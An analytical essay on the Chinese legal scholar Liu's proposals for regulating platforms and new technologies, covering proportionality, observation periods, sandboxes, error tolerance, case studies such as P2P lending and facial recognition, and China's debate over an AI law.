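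Liu mostly discusses algorithms briefly, as part of his work on platforms. In 2020 he wrote that platforms should eliminate algorithmic discrimination and should not use data to overcharge loyal customers. The 2025 article discusses automated penalties in more detail. Meituan, for example, uses statistics and artificial intelligence to look for accounts that disrupt order on its platform. Liu accepts that such systems can be relatively objective and efficient, but says they can also discriminate, make errors or be manipulated. He would therefore require platforms to explain automated penalties and to have a person investigate when a user disputes the system's findings.

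### Objections from competition law and private law

Li Jian (2023), a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticises theories that platforms have a public nature in *数字平台管制* ("Regulating Digital Platforms"). He mainly objects to proposals to treat platforms as common carriers, which must serve everyone alike, or as a new kind of public utility. American courts have long struggled to say which businesses are "affected with a public interest", and in 2022 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether social media platforms are common carriers. Li fears that such a vague idea would bring nearly every platform under regulation.

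He would regulate only natural monopolies, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. In the simplest case, with total output Q divided between two firms, the condition is

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂), where q₁ + q₂ = Q

and C is the cost of production. Li would separate the monopoly part of a platform from its other businesses and make it work with competitors' services.

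Li cites Liu's 2020 article only once, in a footnote listing Chinese scholars influenced by foreign theories of public nature, and does not discuss private power. Some of his criticism still applies to Liu, who also describes platforms as infrastructure and cites K. Sabeel Rahman, one of the American scholars Li criticises. Li's objection that rules against discrimination are hard to enforce unless the regulator sets prices or breaks up companies also applies to Liu's demand for equal treatment and fair pricing.

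The objection is much weaker against requirements of notice, reasons and evidence, which involve no price control. Li's alternative would also do little for the users Liu worries about. Li draws on Francesco Ducci's classification, in which search engines are strong natural monopolies, while e-commerce platforms are weak ones or not monopolies at all. A regulator who followed this classification might not regulate Taobao, however badly it treated its sellers.

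Zhang Lanlan accepts that proportionality can apply outside public law but would use it sparingly in private relationships. She presumes that people who make a contract have balanced their own interests. She would apply proportionality only when that presumption fails, either because one side is strong enough to benefit at the other's expense or because someone abuses a right. Many platform contracts probably meet the first condition. But Zhang would use the test mainly to limit how far the state may intervene to restore the balance, whereas Liu applies it directly to the platform's rules and penalties.

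Zhang also criticises Liu's separate 2021 article on the abuse of rights. He used an imbalance between gain and harm both to infer that a person intended harm and to prove that harm occurred. She thinks applying the proportionality test once is enough.

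## Regulating new technology and artificial intelligence

Liu's wish to restrain platforms without discouraging innovation parallels China's policy for young industries, known as inclusive and prudential regulation (包容审慎监管). Under this policy, officials give new kinds of business time to develop and room to make mistakes, and intervene in proportion to the risk to the public. In a 2022 article on the digital economy, Liu defends the policy and examines how law can keep it from becoming arbitrary.

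### From policy to law

The idea dates from a State Council work plan of May 2016, which required officials to monitor internet and sharing-economy businesses whose prospects they could not yet judge, and to supervise strictly any that carried large potential risks. The phrase followed in January 2017. The idea became a legal rule in Article 55 of the Regulations on Optimising the Business Environment, in force since 1 January 2020. Under Article 55, authorities must write rules suited to the nature of each new technology, industry or business model and leave enough room for it to develop.

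Liu counts WeChat and shared bicycles among the policy's successes. When WeChat was new, people worried about online speech, mobile payments and traders selling through the app, and the government decided to watch before regulating. Shared bicycles cluttered the streets and put users' money and data at risk. In August 2017 ten government departments issued guidelines that let the business continue under supervision. Both services became part of daily life, but they might have done equally well under stricter rules, so their success is weak evidence for the policy.

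### Why flexible regulation is also uncertain

The older method is command and control, in which the government writes a rule in advance, orders firms to follow it and punishes those that don't. Liu thinks it works when officials know an industry well. In a new industry the rules are often missing or out of date. Officials who stretch an old rule to cover the new business may stifle it, but if they hold back and the business collapses, their superiors may blame them for lax enforcement. Some agencies protect themselves by hurriedly issuing documents that are unlawful or unreasonable.

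Under command and control, officials also give one-way orders to firms that know more than they do. Licensing, a common example, can keep out dangerous businesses before they do any harm, but it also keeps out competitors, and Liu warns that firms may bribe officials to get a permit. Strict enforcement can punish people who broke a rule without hurting anyone, as he thinks happened to the ride-hailing driver Chen Chao.

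Flexible regulation avoids these faults by leaving more to officials' judgment, but officials then face the difficulty of deciding whether, when and how to intervene. Article 55 requires "enough" room for development, but Liu admits that nobody can measure objectively how much is enough. Some people would regulate only after serious harm has become very likely, while others would regulate early as a precaution. Liu, citing the American scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, traces this disagreement to optimism and pessimism about technology, and doubts that argument can settle it.

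Firms then find it hard to predict what officials will do. Two agencies may treat the same violation differently, and a city may favour local companies. This is a serious problem for a policy Liu supports, because he regards certainty as the purpose of the rule of law. He attributes the uncertainty to the unpredictability of innovation, weak procedures, excessive discretion, and officials who over-regulate because they fear being blamed for leniency.

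### Liu's remedies

When the direction of a new business is unclear, Liu would have regulators first hold off making rules and set an observation period (观察期), during which they monitor the business and keep estimating its risks. State Council guidance from 2019 recommends such periods and forbids officials to ban a new business out of hand or to ignore it. Jilin province's market regulator set periods of one to two years in 2018, and Laoshan, a district of Qingdao, did the same in 2020.

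The period should end early if officials come to understand the risks, or if the business crosses a safety line. Liu warns that regulators can wait too long. Once a technology is stable and has many users, the public may resist regulation even when the harm is obvious and widespread, and late intervention may be weak or impossible. He also takes this point from Crootof and Ard. It makes delay the riskiest of his proposals, because the number of users grows while the regulator waits for better evidence.

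When officials decide to act, Liu wants them to open the decision to the public. Besides the usual hearings and expert meetings, he recommends regulatory impact analysis, a structured assessment of a rule's good and bad effects, carried out before or after the rule's adoption. He bases this analysis on his four-step proportionality test. He also wants officials to revisit the decision as the risks change.

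Chinese law already contains parts of this procedure. Under national rules on major administrative decisions, officials may, but need not, forecast a decision's costs and benefits. Under the business environment regulations, they must examine new licensing requirements for legality, necessity and reasonableness. The main practical obstacle is that data are poorest when a business is new. An agency assessing an unfamiliar kind of loan in its first year has little evidence of how many borrowers will default. Liu's demand for later review partly addresses this problem, because officials can replace their guesses once they have data.

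Experiments are a way to get that data. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the regulatory sandbox in 2015. China's central bank began a similar programme for financial technology in 2019, and in February 2022 five government departments started one for car safety. Liu expects regulators and firms to learn from each other, but he sees a risk that regulators will grow too close to the firms. He therefore wants an independent body to evaluate the results.

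He also wants an error-tolerance mechanism (容错机制), which reduces or waives liability for good-faith mistakes. Liu writes that enforcement need not always be strict and that officials need not pursue every violation, contrary to a well-known Chinese legal slogan that demands both. A firm that broke a rule could agree to reform its compliance system and receive a lighter penalty, or none, after a trial period. Authorities could choose not to punish minor offenders at all. In 2021 Shanxi province listed 81 matters on which its market regulators could waive penalties, and the revised Administrative Penalty Law of the same year added provisions on harmless conduct, first offences and conduct without fault.

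The lists probably do more than any of his other proposals to make enforcement predictable, because a shopkeeper can read them. They work less well for new technology, because officials can only list violations that someone has already thought of, such as a labelling mistake that shops have made for years.

Liu also believes officials need some protection, or they will keep choosing the strictest option. Article 7 of the business environment regulations allows reduced liability for officials whose experiments go wrong. Communist Party policy distinguishes between mistakes made through inexperience and knowing violations of the law, and between honest errors and self-dealing. Liu thinks Article 7 is still too abstract and needs detailed procedures to prevent abuse.

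All this gives officials more freedom, so his last proposal is to supervise them. Agencies would check that new rules are lawful and that regulatory measures don't harm competition, for example by setting unfair conditions for entering a market. Courts would examine the rules behind a disputed decision and consider whether the decision was reasonable as well as legal. Judicial review will probably correct harshness more often than leniency, because a company that has just paid a large fine has a strong reason to sue, while people harmed by a lightly regulated product may not know it for years.

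### Lending, coin offerings and facial recognition

Liu uses several industries to show how hard it is to know when to intervene, but he does not apply his remedies to them. Peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend to strangers online, is the clearest case of regulators being too lenient. China's first such platform, Paipaidai (拍拍贷), opened in 2007, when much of internet finance needed no licence. The industry grew wildly until a wave of platforms failed in 2018 and investors lost heavily.

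Liu accepts that regulators were too lenient, but says the outcome also reflects how uncertain the industry's future was. That uncertainty only partly excuses them. The dangers he lists are illegal fundraising, fraud and money laundering, which are old crimes that financial regulators knew well, although they could not know how common these would become.

A two-year observation period for the whole industry, beginning in 2007, would have forced regulators to make a decision nine years before the collapse. But the programmes in Jilin and Laoshan are mainly for individual young firms. If each new lending platform had received its own two-year period, some part of the industry would always have been under observation, and regulators would never have faced a deadline for judging the industry as a whole. A sandbox would probably have protected investors better, provided it capped how much the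 platforms could borrow from the public.

In 2017 China's central bank and six other departments banned all initial coin offerings, which are sales of digital tokens. Liu thinks a total ban was not necessarily the most suitable measure. He accepts that criminals used the offerings, but he also thinks they gave young blockchain companies quick access to money. He points out that Germany judged tokens case by case, the United States treated some offerings as public sales of securities, and Singapore and Australia classified tokens by the rights they carried.

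These comparisons show that milder rules were possible, but not that they prevented fraud equally well, as they must for the ban to fail the necessity step of Liu's own test. The case against the ban is stronger at the balancing step, where officials would weigh the fraud it prevented against the honest projects it stopped. They would find it very hard to estimate how many honest projects were stopped, since companies that never raised money leave few traces. This also helps to explain why cautious officials like bans, because losses from leniency appear in the news and losses from a ban mostly go unseen.

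Regulators made both errors with ride-hailing. Early on, almost anyone with a car and a driving licence could join, and the companies fought price wars with large subsidies. In 2016 the government extended its taxi permit system to ride-hailing, requiring separate permits for the platform, the driver and the car. Some cities added conditions about drivers' household registration or education. Many drivers carried on without the permits. Liu blames the regulators' habit of applying old methods to new businesses. An impact analysis might have exposed the problem by estimating how many drivers could meet the conditions.

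Facial recognition is the hardest case for a wait-and-see policy. The technology helps with public security and management, but a face identifies a person directly, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password. The European Union's data protection law, in force from 2018, strongly protected facial data, and San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using the technology in 2019. China was already using it widely, and companies and public bodies had collected a great deal of facial data, before the country adopted specific rules in 2021. The Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation that July, and the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August.

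Liu asks whether China was too lenient with facial recognition and leaves the question open. His reasoning suggests that it was. Tolerating errors makes sense when people can correct them, as when a city moves badly parked bicycles or a regulator refunds a fine. But some of the harm from facial recognition is irreversible, and an observation period lets it happen while officials watch. Liu's exception for businesses that cross a safety line could cover this, but he does not say that irreversible harm is enough to trigger it.

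### Local governments and growth

Liu mostly treats bad timing as a problem of knowledge, procedure and officials' fear of blame. Lu Chao, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, puts more weight on what local governments want. In *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践* ("Inclusive and Prudential Regulation in Administrative Law Theory and Chinese Practice"), Lu (2024) argues that local practice often fails to balance leniency and caution because China is a "developmental state", whose government prioritizes economic growth. Lu also thinks the policy needs a mature system of administrative law and a capable bureaucracy.

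If officials mainly lack information, impact analysis and sandboxes should improve their decisions, but if they want local companies to grow, they may use the same tools to justify leniency they had already chosen. Liu's examples give Lu some support. Laoshan gave observation periods chiefly to firms that fitted the district's industrial policy, a criterion based on economic usefulness that has little to do with risk. Liu does mention local protectionism, and the competition reviews he proposes would help against it, but they would do less about a city that is equally lenient to every firm in a dangerous industry.

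Neither explanation covers every case. National bodies imposed the harsh coin ban, while local governments made the ride-hailing rules stricter than the national ones. A desire for growth can explain leniency towards a promising industry, but cities also have older businesses to protect.

### What Liu has said about artificial intelligence

Liu has made few known statements on AI. In the 2022 article, he lists it with blockchain and big data as a source of new businesses, and with cloud computing and the internet of things as a technology that helps innovators share information. He mentions self-driving cars once, saying that existing traffic rules are hard to apply to them. He discusses facial recognition at more length, but as a matter of privacy and security. The article, published some months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, does not discuss chatbots.

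Liu's most specific demands about automated systems are in his 2025 article on platform penalties, where he wants platforms to explain automated decisions and have a person review disputed ones. These demands protect users who face penalties, but they do not address how the state should regulate the companies that develop AI.

In March 2025 Liu gave the opening lecture of a series on "Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Law" at Beijing Normal University. He spoke about personal data, despite the name of the series, according to Beijing Normal University Law School's *Lecture on Principles of Lawfulness, Justifiability, and Necessity in Personal Information Processing* (2025). He called lawfulness, justifiability, and necessity the "imperial principles" of the field and, as in 2021, linked them to proportionality. Students asked about the supervision of facial recognition, how long companies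 may keep data, and whether platform agreements are legitimate, but the law school's account does not include his answers.

The lecture shows a small development in his thinking about data. In the abstract of his 2021 article on the same principles, he classed lawfulness as formal legality, meaning compliance with existing rules. By 2025 he distinguished this from substantive lawfulness, which also requires data processing to fit broader legal principles. The broader reading could matter for new technology, since a practice that no specific rule forbids might still be unlawful.

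There is no known article or speech by Liu about an AI statute or generative AI, though one may exist, since he writes for newspapers as well as journals. His general principles could support either waiting before passing an AI law or passing one soon, because he advises against hasty rules for businesses that officials don't yet understand but also warns against intervening too late.

### China's debate about an AI law

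Other legal scholars, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, took a more direct approach by drafting a complete bill, an academic proposal with no legal force. Their *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases and give intellectual property protection to work that people create with AI's help. It would also hold developers, providers or users liable for various kinds of misuse. The proposal dates from 16 March 2024 and has special provisions for "critical AI", according to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

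Liu is not on the list of drafters, but he knew some of Zhang's earlier work. His 2022 article cites her book on regulating algorithms where he argues that regulators who fear risk and lack a graduated strategy tend to think stricter and earlier regulation is always better.

Zhang and Yang also contributed to a 2024 forum of eight scholars, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"). The journal editors wrote in their introduction that most scholars now favoured faster legislation but still disagreed about its goals, structure and detailed rules. In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of Zhang's university, called in the newspaper *Legal Daily* for progress on AI legislation, as reported in MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).

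By June 2026 China had committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving ahead with drafting, according to *中国人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation", 2026), an essay in the Hong Kong magazine *Twenty-First Century*. The essay opposes early, strict and comprehensive regulation on the ground that such regulation treats very different technologies and uses as one thing. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Trustworthiness as the Purpose of AI Legislation"), argues that without a general statute, China's AI rules are scattered across many laws, which leaves gaps in some places and duplicate supervision in others. Wang wants a dedicated law whose main purpose is to build trust.

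Independently of Liu, Song Hualin, an administrative lawyer at Nankai University, uses proportionality to justify sorting activities by risk, with licences or bans for the most dangerous and lighter duties for the rest. In *论风险分级分类规制的法治化* ("Risk-Tiered Regulation under the Rule of Law"), Song (2025) notes that local AI rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen encourage information disclosure for products of medium and low risk. Published tiers would reduce the uncertainty that troubles Liu, because a company could work out in advance how closely regulators will supervise it. But officials need to know roughly how dangerous a product is before they can assign it to a tier, and Liu's observation periods are for businesses whose risks they don't yet know.

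*何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境？* ("How to Resolve the Collingridge Dilemma in Regulating Generative AI?", 2025) comes closer to Liu's programme. Its title refers to the problem that a technology is easiest to control when people understand it least and hardest to control once they see its effects, which is essentially Liu's worry about late intervention. The article's solution combines experiments, tolerance of error, public participation and supervision, all of which Liu recommended in 2022. But it begins by clarifying the duties of those involved, whereas Liu began with a delay in making rules.
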